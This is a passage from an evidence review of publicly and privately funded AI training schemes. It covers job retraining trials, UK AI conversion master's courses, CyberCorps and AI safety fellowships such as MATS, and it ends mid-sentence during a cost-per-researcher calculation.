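AI Skills Boost has enough participants for the kind of trial that the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund had to abandon. In estimating the programme's benefits, DSIT assumes that training raises a worker's output by 1%. If earnings rose by the same amount, and the standard deviation of pay was about half the average, a trial would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to detect the gain. If only half of those offered a course took it, each group would need about 160,000. A few large employers could reach that number by offering the course to randomly chosen staff a year before the others, and tax records would supply the earnings data. But a 20-minute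 course probably has an effect much smaller than 1%, which even a trial of this size would miss.

### Training for a named job

The most encouraging results come from sectoral training, which prepares people for particular jobs in one industry, such as IT support or nursing. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues reviewed four randomised evaluations of such programmes for low-paid Americans. The organisations that run them, mostly non-profits, test and interview applicants and accept only those likely to finish. They ask local employers which skills they need and teach those skills over weeks or months. They also coach people in interviews and workplace habits, help with problems such as transport, and introduce graduates to employers.

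In each evaluation, researchers held a lottery among applicants who had passed screening. Winners could join the programme and losers had to look for help elsewhere, so any later difference in average pay between the groups came from the programme or from chance.

| Evaluation | People in the trial | Training | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | 1,286 | Courses at three organisations, for jobs such as medical billing and computer repair | 18% higher over two years |
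| WorkAdvance | 2,564 | Courses at four organisations, in fields such as IT, transport and manufacturing | 14% higher in the second year |
| Year Up | 2,544, aged 18 to 24 | Six months of classes, then a six-month internship | More than 50% higher soon after the internship, with large gains for at least five years |
| Project QUEST | 410 | College courses, mostly for healthcare jobs | Gains after the training that lasted at least nine years |

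Katz and colleagues estimate earnings gains of 12–34% after training. The programmes raised earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs, and much less by helping more people find work. Many graduates also earned certificates that other employers in the industry recognised. The poaching argument for public funding applies much better to such portable skills than to a 20-minute course.

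The gains depended on who ran the training. In WorkAdvance, people who trained in IT at Per Scholas, a New York non-profit, earned about a quarter more in the second year, while those at another of the four organisations gained nothing. Per Scholas had years of experience with the method, and new providers may not do as well. The federal Health Profession Opportunity Grants funded similar training for healthcare jobs on a larger scale. In a large randomised trial, people offered a place gained more healthcare qualifications but had little or no lasting increase in earnings, so aiming training at a particular job and industry is evidently not enough to raise earnings.

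Screening also limits how widely the results apply. WorkAdvance accepted only about one applicant in five. The screening doesn't bias the trials, since the lottery came afterward, but they measured the benefit only for people whom experienced staff had judged ready. Rejected applicants might gain much less from the same course.

Trials of this kind can also overstate the gain to the country. If an employer fills all ten of its vacancies with graduates of a programme, ten other people miss out, and some of them may be in the comparison group. To test for this, a 2013 study in France by Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied how many young jobseekers in each area received help finding work. Part of the benefit came at the expense of jobseekers who got no help. Teaching scarce skills should displace fewer people than helping with job applications, because an employer with nobody suitable to hire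 may leave the post empty.

### Ordinary federal job training

Most publicly funded training in the United States is cheaper and less selective. Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), local offices help people look for work and give some of them vouchers for courses. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that about 200,000 people a year receive vouchers worth $500 million in total, an average of $2,500 each. A place at Year Up cost about $28,000, of which employers paid more than half by sponsoring interns. Voucher holders must also choose among more than 75,000 programmes without comparable data on how former students fared.

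A large randomised trial of WIOA's predecessor assigned about 35,000 jobseekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. In 2017 Kenneth Fortson and colleagues reported that personal help from a careers adviser raised earnings, but that adding access to training vouchers did not raise them further within 30 months. This result is discouraging, but it is an imperfect test of training because many people who weren't offered vouchers found courses elsewhere, and many who were offered them didn't train.

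A national trial of federal training in the late 1980s found modest earnings gains for adults, though none for young people. Jacobs and Canedy therefore understate the results of at least one trial when they write that earlier randomised trials also found no statistically significant gains. Federal training has probably helped some people a little, but its gains have been much smaller than those of the best sectoral programmes.

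### Did retraining move people into safer jobs?

Workers whose jobs are disappearing need a different kind of job, so a year or two of higher pay in the old one may not help them much. Jacobs and Canedy examined whether WIOA had moved people into work that was less likely to be automated. They used about 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023, which cover everyone who received more than basic information, the large majority of whom had no training.

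Each participant received a score between −1 and 1. Half of the score depended on the change in wages, and the other half on whether the person's new job involved less routine work, which is easiest to automate. A score of zero meant nothing changed. The median was 0.01 and the average 0.05. Wages accounted for most of the improvement, and the routine content of people's work hardly changed. About 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

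These scores are probably too high. Jacobs and Canedy had to leave out people with no earnings after the programme, who presumably did worst. Many others joined after losing a job, and their pay would have recovered somewhat even without help. Without a comparison group, Jacobs and Canedy can't tell how much of the average score WIOA caused. However, they followed people for only a year, so they may have missed later gains, since workers who switch industries often earn less at first and more later.

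Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes had the best scores. This agrees with the sectoral trials, but employers choose their apprentices, so some of the difference may come from the people they picked. In 2023–24, apprenticeships made up 2% of WIOA training, and less than 10% of WIOA training involved paid training on the job.

Whether a job is routine is also a poor guide to whether AI will change it. Older software replaced clerks who followed fixed rules, but current models can draft contracts and write code. A clerk who retrains as a junior analyst would score well on the index but might be more exposed to AI than before. Jacobs and Canedy accept this and describe their study as one of past automation.

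### Retraining workers whose jobs AI may change

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Benjamin Hyman, Benjamin Lahey and colleagues studied more than 1.6 million periods of federal job training from 2012 to 2023. They classed occupations by how much their tasks overlap with what AI can do, and compared people who had trained with similar people who had received only job-search help.

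Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI earned more after training, and their gains were only 25% smaller than those of workers from less exposed occupations. Among the highly exposed workers, those who trained for occupations in which AI plays a large part gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

Hyman and colleagues estimate that 25–40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them for more AI-intensive work earn more. They consider this a large share, given that most of the people they studied had low incomes.

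This is better evidence on the effect of training than Jacobs and Canedy's, because it has a comparison group. But matching can account only for characteristics in the records. People who get a voucher and finish a course may be more determined than others of the same age and past pay, and would probably have earned more anyway. The gains also came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate may be worth more when employers have to look beyond their usual applicants. If AI reduces hiring in offices, as many workers fear, the same training could be worth much less.

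The two studies are compatible because people can earn more after a course and still return to the occupation they left. A training programme may therefore be a reasonable way to help someone through unemployment without preparing them for a lasting change in demand for their work. Governments expecting such a change could also consider wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay for people who take a lower-paid job after being laid off. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that a version for American workers who lost jobs to foreign trade increased short-run employment and long-run earnings.

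### Confidence, skill and pay

Completing a course doesn't show that someone learned anything, uses it at work or earns more as a result. The expectations of firms and employees in the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund suggest that fewer people reach each of these steps. Among approved firms, 89% expected trained employees to become more confident with AI, but only 33% expected the firm to become more productive. Among the employees, 16% saw a better chance of a pay rise as a benefit of using AI.

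Confidence is the easiest training outcome to raise and the least reliable. In Ipsos's survey of employees, 81% said they understood the opportunities AI offered, but only 46% thought they could check the quality of its output. A confident worker who can't check the output may do worse work than one who avoids AI.

Short training in using AI can make workers worse at some tasks. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some used OpenAI's GPT-4, some used GPT-4 after a short training session on it, and the rest worked without AI. The training slightly improved work on tasks that suited the model. On a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, about 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of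 those who also had the training. The training seems to have made people trust the model more, including when it was wrong. Today's models would solve many problems that GPT-4 couldn't, so these percentages are out of date. A course could still do the same harm wherever current models fail, unless it teaches people to recognise those failures.

Even useful skills may not raise pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports that AI chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no measurable effect on earnings by 2024. Chatbots were much weaker then than in 2026, but employers decide how workers use the time they save and may simply give them more to do.

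DSIT supports its case for AI Skills Boost with research from the International Monetary Fund, which associates AI skills in Britain with pay about 7.5–8% higher within the same occupation. But people with AI skills may also be more ambitious or work for richer firms, and they have often built AI systems or used them for years. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much a short course would raise anyone's pay.

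Some British evidence on training has similar weaknesses. FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI* reports that adding basic digital and AI skills to programmes for the unemployed almost doubled participants' chances of getting a job. FutureDotNow, a digital skills organisation, ran the pilot with Accenture and another partner and describes it as a "rapid proof-of-concept". A doubling would be far beyond the results of most job training trials, so the claim needs a comparison with people who were equally likely to find work beforehand. Skills England's *Supporting case studies* describes a consultancy whose clients reported smoother work and more confident staff after it trained them, but clients who had just paid for training have some reason to think it worked.

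### Getting people to take part and raising their pay

*What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026) drew on workshops, case studies and a national survey of employers. Employers said that cost and a lack of protected time and staff capacity stopped them from training people, and seldom blamed a lack of awareness. When asked what would help, 50% chose flexibility, 46% lower cost and 44% more staff capacity. Ameen recommends short units that people can fit around their jobs, practice on real tasks, paid time to learn and courses tailored to each industry. Training should also make clear when not to use AI, which the Boston consultants needed to know.

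Much of this is sensible, and the advice to build training around real tasks is consistent with the American trials. But Ameen measured what employers wanted and what participants thought had worked, not changes in participants' pay. Making training easier to attend may also make it less valuable. A busy firm can schedule a one-hour unit more easily than a three-month course, but the programmes that raised earnings substantially took weeks or months and required much more of participants.

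Those programmes combined screening, recognised certificates, employers' involvement and help in finding a job. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matter most. Some would be cheap to add to British schemes. For example, an employer could help set a course's final test and agree to interview everyone who passes. Britain's Skills Bootcamps already guarantee an interview. Other features are expensive. At Year Up's cost per person, training the 10 million workers Britain hopes to reach would cost about $280 billion. A few million pounds would pay for a short introduction to AI for a great many people, or for a few hundred people to get the kind of training that has raised earnings for years.

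## Whether funded degrees and conversion schemes produce more AI specialists

Building AI systems takes far more training than using them, so governments that want more AI specialists mostly pay for degrees. The quickest of these are conversion courses, master's degrees that train graduates of other subjects in a new field in about a year. England has subsidised conversion courses in AI and data science since 2020.

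The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, ran the programme with funding from DSIT. The first phase cost £13.5 million, with £3.5 million for universities to develop courses and £10 million for 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each, mainly for women, Black students and disabled students. The aim was to add 2,500 highly skilled people to the British AI and data science workforce by autumn 2023. Over three years, 28 universities enrolled 7,604 students.

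Mellors-Bourne (2024) evaluated this phase for the Careers Research & Advisory Centre (CRAC), a non-profit. Nearly all the universities had designed a course and admitted students within a year of receiving funding, during the pandemic. The courses also reached their intended students. About three quarters of the students whose first degrees the universities recorded had studied something other than computing, AI or data science, and 73% of those who answered a survey had been working before they enrolled.

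### From enrolments to jobs

CRAC couldn't measure the original target because many students were still studying when the evaluation ended. It used a substitute target of 2,500 graduates by spring 2023, which the courses easily beat. Mellors-Bourne expected the courses to produce at least 6,000 graduates eventually. In *Postgraduate conversion courses in data science and artificial intelligence*, the Office for Students claims that the programme exceeded its target of 2,500 graduates entering the workforce, but the evidence it gives is the number of people who enrolled.

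Most of the growth in enrolment came from students from abroad. The number of UK students fell from 780 in the first year to 512 in the third, while the total rose from 1,393 to 3,656, so the UK share dropped from 56% to 14%. The courses enrolled only a little over 2,000 UK students over the three years, so the programme could have added 2,500 people to the workforce only if some foreign graduates stayed in the UK.

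CRAC's data on jobs come from 265 graduates, out of thousands, who answered a survey a few months after finishing. Of these, 38% had started a new job, 7% had an offer, 8% had begun a doctorate and 36% were still looking. Among the 118 who described their work, 88% had a job that Mellors-Bourne counted, by a generous definition, as directly related to the course. Half of the 118 worked for an employer that uses data science or AI, which could be almost any large company, and only 29% worked for a specialist data or AI organisation. Most had data-related job titles, so many were probably analysts rather than people who build AI systems.

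These figures allow a rough estimate of how many graduates entered the workforce. Up to 5,000 students had probably finished by the time of the evaluation. If 45% of them had a new job or an offer within a few months, and 88% of those jobs were relevant, about 2,000 people had entered the workforce by then and others would have followed. The programme may therefore have met its original target a little late. But only about one in ten of the graduates CRAC tried to reach replied, and those who had found work may have been more likely to reply. CRAC also tried to survey graduates a year after they finished, but only 37 of up to 900 eligible graduates replied, partly because university alumni offices were reluctant to forward the invitation.

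### Students who would have enrolled anyway

Even an accurate count of graduates in AI jobs would overstate what the programme achieved, because some of them would have taken a similar course without it. More than half of the students surveyed had applied for other postgraduate courses, and 38% had applied for another conversion course in a similar subject.

National figures provide some limited evidence. The table compares the programme with all other British master's-level courses that have "artificial intelligence" or "data science" in their titles. I calculated the numbers for other courses by subtraction, so they are approximate.

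| Year | New students in the programme | New students elsewhere | UK students in the programme | UK students elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 0 | 3,905 | 0 | 1,220 |
| 2020/21 | 1,393 | 6,490 | 780 | 2,250 |
| 2021/22 | 2,555 | 8,270 | 767 | 1,980 |

Courses outside the programme more than doubled their intake in two years. Mellors-Bourne reports that the programme's students made up 87% of the growth in 2021/22, but that figure divides the programme's entire intake that year by the national increase over the year before. The programme grew by 1,162 students, which is 40% of the national increase.

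The programme alone is unlikely to explain the rise in UK students. Their number had grown by 36% in 2019/20. At that rate, about 1,660 would have started in 2020/21, but 3,030 did. Funded courses took 780 students, so they can explain at most 57% of the extra 1,370. The pandemic probably explains much of the rest, because graduates often stay in education when jobs are scarce. UK numbers fell in 2021/22, both inside and outside the programme.

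The scholarships are easier to judge because CRAC surveyed the recipients. Half of the UK recipients who replied said they would not have enrolled without the money, compared with a quarter of those from abroad. If they were right, each additional UK student cost £20,000 in scholarships and each additional foreign student £40,000. Foreign students received 371 of the 952 scholarships because too few eligible UK students applied after the first year. DSIT then limited the next phase to people who qualify for a British postgraduate loan, most of whom live in the UK.

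The money for developing courses looks like better value, at about £460 per enrolled student. But universities had a strong reason to open these courses anyway. Mellors-Bourne estimates that the courses earned them about £100 million in fees. The grants may mostly have persuaded universities to start sooner, or to accept students without a technical degree.

### The second phase

The second phase funded scholarships for 2023/24 and 2024/25 on courses that make up about a third of master's-level AI and data science courses in England. Universities awarded 1,578 scholarships, worth £15.8 million. CRAC's third interim report, the Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026), reports at least 8,710 enrolments. Universities had earlier reported 5,350 students for 2023/24 alone, but official student records, which CRAC considers more reliable,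 show 4,250. Those records leave out three universities with poor data.

This phase also has a comparison group, a sample of 4,755 students on AI and data science master's courses outside the programme.

| Share of 2023/24 students | Scholarship holders | Others on funded courses | Courses outside the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | 36% | 33% |
| Disabled | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| Black (UK students only) | 37% | 15% | 14% |
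| First degree in a distant subject (UK students only) | 79% | 64% | 37% |

The scholarships account for nearly all the difference in sex, disability and ethnicity. Students who paid their own way on the funded courses looked much like students elsewhere, except that far more of them came from distant subjects such as history or biology. The courses evidently attract people from other fields even without scholarships, and the scholarships change who can afford to switch.

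None of this shows that the country gained specialists. If a woman who would have taken a data science degree in Leeds takes one in Birmingham because it comes with £10,000, the funded courses gain a woman and the comparison group loses one. The gap between them then overstates the programme's effect, since the number of specialists stays the same. CRAC says it has not tried to estimate how many students would have taken a course without a scholarship.

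The early job results are also weaker than in the first phase. Of 239 graduates who replied, 29% had a new job or an offer and 12% had started a doctorate, for a total of 41%, compared with 53% in the first phase. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large in samples of this size, though different kinds of people may have replied in each phase. Only 13 of the 65 with a new job or offer were joining a specialist data or AI organisation.

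CRAC promised a final report in autumn 2026, with more on jobs and on what students would have done otherwise. The Office for Students' page on the programme, last updated in February, doesn't list a final report. Britain already links student records to tax records, so the government could compare these graduates' later earnings with those of people who took other master's degrees. It could also compare scholarship winners with eligible applicants who missed out. There were many of these in 2024/25, when universities had 1,974 eligible applications for 810 scholarships.

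### What industry paid for

In the second phase, companies were meant to pay for scholarships alongside the state. An earlier report in the same series, the Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2024), shows that universities had proposed to raise £1.08 million for scholarships from industry, but companies had pledged or confirmed only £285,859 by March 2024. Group GTI, a firm the programme hired to find sponsors, approached 2,196 potential partners over two years and secured 12 scholarships. Its contract ended in May 2024.

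Some of the pledges then fell through. CRAC had counted 26 industry scholarships in spring 2024, but universities' final reports listed 12. The state paid for 1,578, so companies funded less than 1% of the total.

Companies were more generous with non-cash help, such as placements, mentoring and software. By March 2024 they had promised about £6.3 million of it, including £3.8 million in licences for one product, the data analysis software SAS Viya. Such licences, like the free courses on the AI Skills Hub, cost the supplier little. DSIT funded the second year of scholarships partly in response to the amount of industry support that the universities and Group GTI had reported. The total value of the promised non-cash help later fell to £5.5 million.

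In the second phase, 53% of graduates who replied were dissatisfied with their opportunities to engage with industry, and universities struggled to find enough placements for large classes. Most students who got a placement in the first phase valued it.

Companies probably declined to pay for scholarships because other firms could poach the graduates, and because they could hire graduates whom taxpayers had already sponsored. Public funding for scholarships ended after 2024/25. Most universities expect to offer very few scholarships or none, though they expect most of the courses to continue. Several warned that their students may become less diverse without scholarships.

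### Schemes that come with a job

Some governments tie the training they fund to a job, which makes them more likely to benefit from it. The table compares four schemes.

| Scheme | Link to a job | People trained | Placed in work | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English conversion courses | None | At least 6,000 expected from the first phase | 45% of 265 respondents had a new job or offer | Not measured |
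| US CyberCorps | Graduates owe the government a period of work | 5,341 by October 2025 | 95.3% | 52% of 440 respondents spent at least three years in their first position |
| Singapore's AI Apprenticeship Programme | Apprentices work on a real project for an organisation | Several hundred since 2018 | About nine in ten, by its own account | No long-run figure |
| UK AI Accelerator | Trainees are already public servants | 49 in the first year | All had jobs already | Not reported |

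CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service has the longest record. It trains people to protect government computers, and pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years. In return, graduates must work in an approved job, usually in the federal government, for as long as they received the scholarship. Anyone who doesn't start within 18 months must normally repay the money, or it becomes a student loan. According to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), more than 80% of graduates who found their first job between 2015 and 2025 did so within six months. The National Security Agency has hired 846 of them, more than any other employer.

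The 95.3% placement rate covers everyone since the scheme began, so it hardly reflects recent hiring problems. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reported that by October 2025 federal hiring freezes had left many recruits without jobs and at risk of debt. Students told CyberScoop that state and local cybersecurity jobs were just as scarce. Nextgov's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) reported that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, had promised a "mass deferment" of students' deadlines once that autumn's government shutdown ended. The agency also planned to encourage other agencies to use the scheme when hiring, MeriTalk reported. The scheme stopped enrolling new students that autumn and resumed in January 2026. In April, CyberScoop reported that the federal cybersecurity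 agency, CISA, would take no CyberCorps interns over the summer, and that some of the applicants had also had their plans disrupted the year before.

The design has a serious weakness because the student carries the risk that the government will stop hiring, which only the government can control. A contract that cancelled the debt whenever agencies froze recruitment would be fairer and would probably attract more cautious applicants.

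CyberCorps is becoming CyberAICorps, which covers both the use of AI in cyber defence and the security of AI systems themselves. The second area overlaps with safety research, so the programme could eventually supply staff to the government bodies that test AI models. NSF plans up to 25 projects a year, with as much as $2.5 million for each scholarship award, and has announced the first awards, to 14 universities. No one has graduated under the new scheme yet, so there are no placement figures. CyberCorps trained few researchers, as only about 3.5% of its graduates since 2018 earned doctorates. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the academics who run CyberCorps courses want room for more doctoral students. They also want the government to consider measures of success besides placing every graduate in a federal job.

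AI Singapore, a national research and training body, pays apprentices a stipend while they learn and then puts them in teams that build an AI system for a real organisation. The apprenticeship lasted nine months when it began in 2018. Applicants have to pass a technical test, so most already know how to program, and many have taught themselves some machine learning. This allows the training to be short and helps explain the high placement rate. Some apprentices would have found AI jobs without the programme, and AI Singapore hasn't compared them with applicants who narrowly failed the test. For a small country, though, a few hundred engineers who have finished one project may be more useful than several thousand people with certificates.

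Britain's AI Accelerator trains existing public employees, preparing data analysts to become data scientists, and data scientists and engineers to become machine learning engineers. A government blog post, *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026), reports 49 graduates in the year after its launch in March 2025, including 25 from 17 public organisations in its second cross-government group. Some departments wanted more places than they could get, and the Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency was the first to pay for a group of its own. This spending is a better sign of the scheme's value than a satisfaction survey, because departments have other uses for the money. Trainees already have jobs, so the scheme does not need to place them, but it gives them skills that companies pay more for.

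### Keeping the people they train

Specialists trained with government money may move abroad or join private employers. Whether that counts as a loss depends on the programme's purpose. If Britain wants a larger AI industry, a graduate who joins a London start-up is a success and one who moves to California is a failure. Neither graduate helps a government department that needs staff to check its own AI systems.

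The English survey is encouraging about how many graduates stay in the country. Of the first-phase graduates with jobs, 95% were working in the UK, although 44% had come from abroad. In the second phase, 86% were working in the UK. But CRAC surveyed graduates soon after their courses ended, and those who had gone home may have been less likely to reply. Foreign graduates were also slower to find work: in the first phase, 42% had a new job, an offer or a doctoral place, against 73% of UK graduates. A Graduate visa usually lets someone with a new British master's degree work for two years, and the government is cutting that to 18 months for people who apply from January 2027. Many of those who stayed may therefore have to leave unless an employer sponsors them.

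Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues found in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019) that more than 80% of foreigners who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later. Foreign master's students in Britain may behave differently because they have spent one year in the country rather than five or six. American visa policy has also become much less welcoming since 2019.

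Keeping people in research is harder still. Hambrusch, Pollock and colleagues (2025) report in *Reversing the Computing Research Workforce Shortfall* that the number of domestic students earning bachelor's degrees in computing at American universities each year rose by more than 65,000 between 2010 and 2023. The number earning doctorates rose by 433, or one for every 150 extra graduates. The researchers blame technology companies, which offer students internships in their third year and then permanent jobs, and propose a fellowship that would reach students before those internships. The paper comes from the Computing Research Association, whose member departments would benefit from more doctoral students, but that interest does not easily explain the numbers. Paying for more first degrees or conversion courses may do little for research unless something also persuades graduates to stay at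 university.

The best evidence on public service comes from CyberCorps, but it is incomplete. NSF surveyed 440 graduates one to eight years after they finished their compulsory service, and 48% had spent less than three years in their first position. Some of these graduates had only changed jobs within the same agency, so the share who left government must be smaller. The service requirement also keeps people in place for up to three years, so the early figures partly reflect that obligation. A more useful measure would be the share still working anywhere in government five years after their required service ended. In May 2025 the government finished changing its student database to record how long graduates stay in their first jobs, too late for the 2025 report.

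## Whether fellowships produce more safety researchers

Fellowships take people who already have most of the skills they need, such as programming or research, and try to turn them into safety researchers within a few months, whereas conversion courses teach graduates a new subject. The largest fellowship, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), is run by an American non-profit that publishes more about its selection and results than most similar programmes.

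### From application to placement

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, its summer 2026 programme received 2,203 applications and offered places to 126 people (5.7%). Language models removed applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against written criteria. For applicants who wanted to run experiments on AI models, by far the largest group, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The 804 people who passed this screening could then apply to particular mentors.

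The mentors make the final choice. They invited 519 applicants to a test or an interview and ranked the 189 they were willing to take. MATS put the 63 of those 189 who didn't get an offer on a waiting list.

Mentors volunteer their time and come from non-profits and from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each fellow works on a project with one mentor, and a research manager employed by MATS helps keep it on track. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median mentor in that round got 10% more done because of the research managers' help.

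The autumn 2026 MATS programme lasted ten weeks. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, fellows received $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. About three quarters of fellows usually stay on with funding for another 6 to 12 months. After that, they look for jobs at safety organisations or AI companies, start their own organisations or work independently. MATS can't promise anyone a job, but a reference from a well-known mentor helps.

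### Who pays for fellowships

Most of the money comes from philanthropists. MATS's main funder is Coefficient Giving, and each additional fellow costs $40,800, according to Ryan Kidd, who helps run the programme. Extensions may add to that cost. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, lists $2.3 million for the extensions of a single cohort in *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025). That would be about $31,000 each if 75 fellows stayed on. Good Ventures also gave $25.6 million in June 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, and $1.7 million that April to a summer fellowship run by PIBBSS, according to its *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*.

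Companies have started funding fellowships too. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. The pay comes to about $16,700 a month, more than three times the MATS stipend, though MATS also houses and feeds its fellows. Anthropic has expanded the programme beyond safety to include reinforcement learning and machine-learning performance, so some of its fellows are probably training to be AI specialists rather than safety researchers.

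Governments pay for much less of this. The closest public equivalent may be the safety research programme that the Canadian government funds at CIFAR, a research charity. In 2025 it gave ten projects C$100,000 each for a year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers per project (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The programme awarded C$2.4 million over the whole year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Postdocs already have a doctorate and a supervisor, so the grant mainly influences which subject they work on.

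Britain's AISI hires researchers as staff, some on secondment, according to UK AISI's *Careers*, and its grants pay for projects. It also helps with other organisations' fellowships. Its researchers have supervised fellows at LASR Labs, a London programme, according to *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*. In summer 2026 it suggested projects for fellows at GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. This help costs AISI little money but takes up senior researchers' time.

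The British government funds AI fellowships on a larger scale, but with other aims. UKRI (2026) announced 20 Turing AI Fellows in November, who share more than £39 million. Three of the fellowships aim to bring leading AI researchers to Britain, and the other 17 help experts in other subjects use AI. One fellow will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for spotting extremely rare events, which may overlap with safety research. Another will use AI to read a million old wills. The fellowships average nearly £2 million each and are for established scientists.

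Coefficient Giving spent about $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and expects to spend $1 billion in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. With that much private money available, a public grant to an established fellowship programme such as MATS could easily replace a donation instead of adding to the programme's funding. But donors' plans can change. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has supported doctoral students and postdocs in AI safety since 2021, is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders its fellowships, according to the institute's *Fellowships*.

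### Where the alumni go

MATS's best-known result is that 80% of the people who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety. Kidd also says that about 10% have founded safety organisations or teams. The 80% comes from looking up alumni online, which found information on 242 of 292 people (83%). This is better than a survey because alumni with disappointing careers can't exclude themselves by ignoring an email, though some may have no public profile. About 10% of alumni were working to make AI more capable, but few of those were at the leading companies.

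MATS has also surveyed its alumni. An earlier survey got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. The latest, in the third quarter of 2025, got 123. MATS doesn't give a response rate for that survey, but it would be about 28% if the survey went to all 446 people who had taken part by then.

In the 2025 survey, about 95% of the 106 respondents whom MATS could match to its application records said they worked at a safety organisation, compared with 80% found by looking people up. The two figures cover different years and perhaps different definitions, but keener and more successful alumni are also more likely to reply, which would raise the survey figure. About 80% of the same respondents appear to work at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. MATS (2026) advises treating the survey as an upper bound.

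An independent researcher looked at 647 participants in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. The share working in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure, but the researcher used AI tools and personal judgement to classify jobs and described the results as a rough guide. About 4.5%, or roughly 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That is fewer than critics of safety training might fear, though even 30 good researchers could speed up a company's progress.

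The more reliable finding is that many people take more than one fellowship. About 12% of fellows had already done another, and 11% did another afterwards. Fellows at ERA, in Cambridge, were especially likely to go on to another fellowship (20%), while those at MATS were more likely to have done one before (15%). Some of this repetition is sensible, since three months is a short time to change careers. But if a physicist attends ERA and then MATS before joining AISI, both programmes can count the same job as a success. Adding up their alumni figures would then overstate how many safety researchers the fellowships had produced, even if every figure were accurate.

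### Would they have got there anyway?

These numbers don't measure how many alumni would have become safety researchers without a fellowship. MATS accepts about one applicant in 17, and mentors look for people who have already shown that they can do research. People like that who want to work on safety have a good chance of entering the field without a fellowship. In the earlier MATS survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend.

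When MATS asked alumni about its influence in the earlier survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" could mean a 10% chance, and MATS combined the two answers, so the result is weak evidence of how many papers the programme added. On a separate question, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

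Some individual accounts are impressive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, has said that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. Apollo is one of the four groups that OpenAI now lets assess its models from the inside, so if Hobbhahn is right, this one organisation could justify many failed fellowships. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another organisation founded by alumni, thinks something like Timaeus's research would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

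Whether a fellowship produces more researchers also depends on how it helps fellows. When MATS asked in 2025 what had made a difference, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. New skills increase the number of people who can do the work, but a stronger CV may only help a fellow beat another applicant who would have done the job equally well.

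In 2026 a specialist in programme evaluation, new to AI safety, examined what 17 of these programmes had published. At least $70 million had gone into such programmes, but none of the 17 had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave its full cost per successful participant. The specialist found MATS among the most open. Better-funded programmes tended to publish less, and AI Safety Camp, which has a small budget, was the only one to commission and publish an outside assessment.

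Kidd replied that the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't expect every one of them to owe their career to the programme. He argued that people who could get a full-time safety job immediately would presumably take it. He opposed selecting fellows at random because mentors are volunteers who want to work with the best applicants. The results also take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long time for someone who expects AI to match human abilities within a few years. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but had not published its findings.

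ML4Good, which runs short training camps, responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment has no comparison group either, but ML4Good plans to add one for its next cohort.

Kidd's objection is a good one against a lottery, but it doesn't apply to following up people MATS has already rejected, since that takes nothing from mentors or fellows. Coefficient Giving's unpublished investigations may be careful, but a finance ministry deciding whether to fund a similar scheme can't use them.

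### The cost of an additional researcher

Suppose a place costs $50,000 and 80% of fellows end up in safety research. Each fellow in safety research then appears to cost $62,500. But the fellowship should get credit only for those who would otherwise have done something else, so the cost of each additional researcher is:

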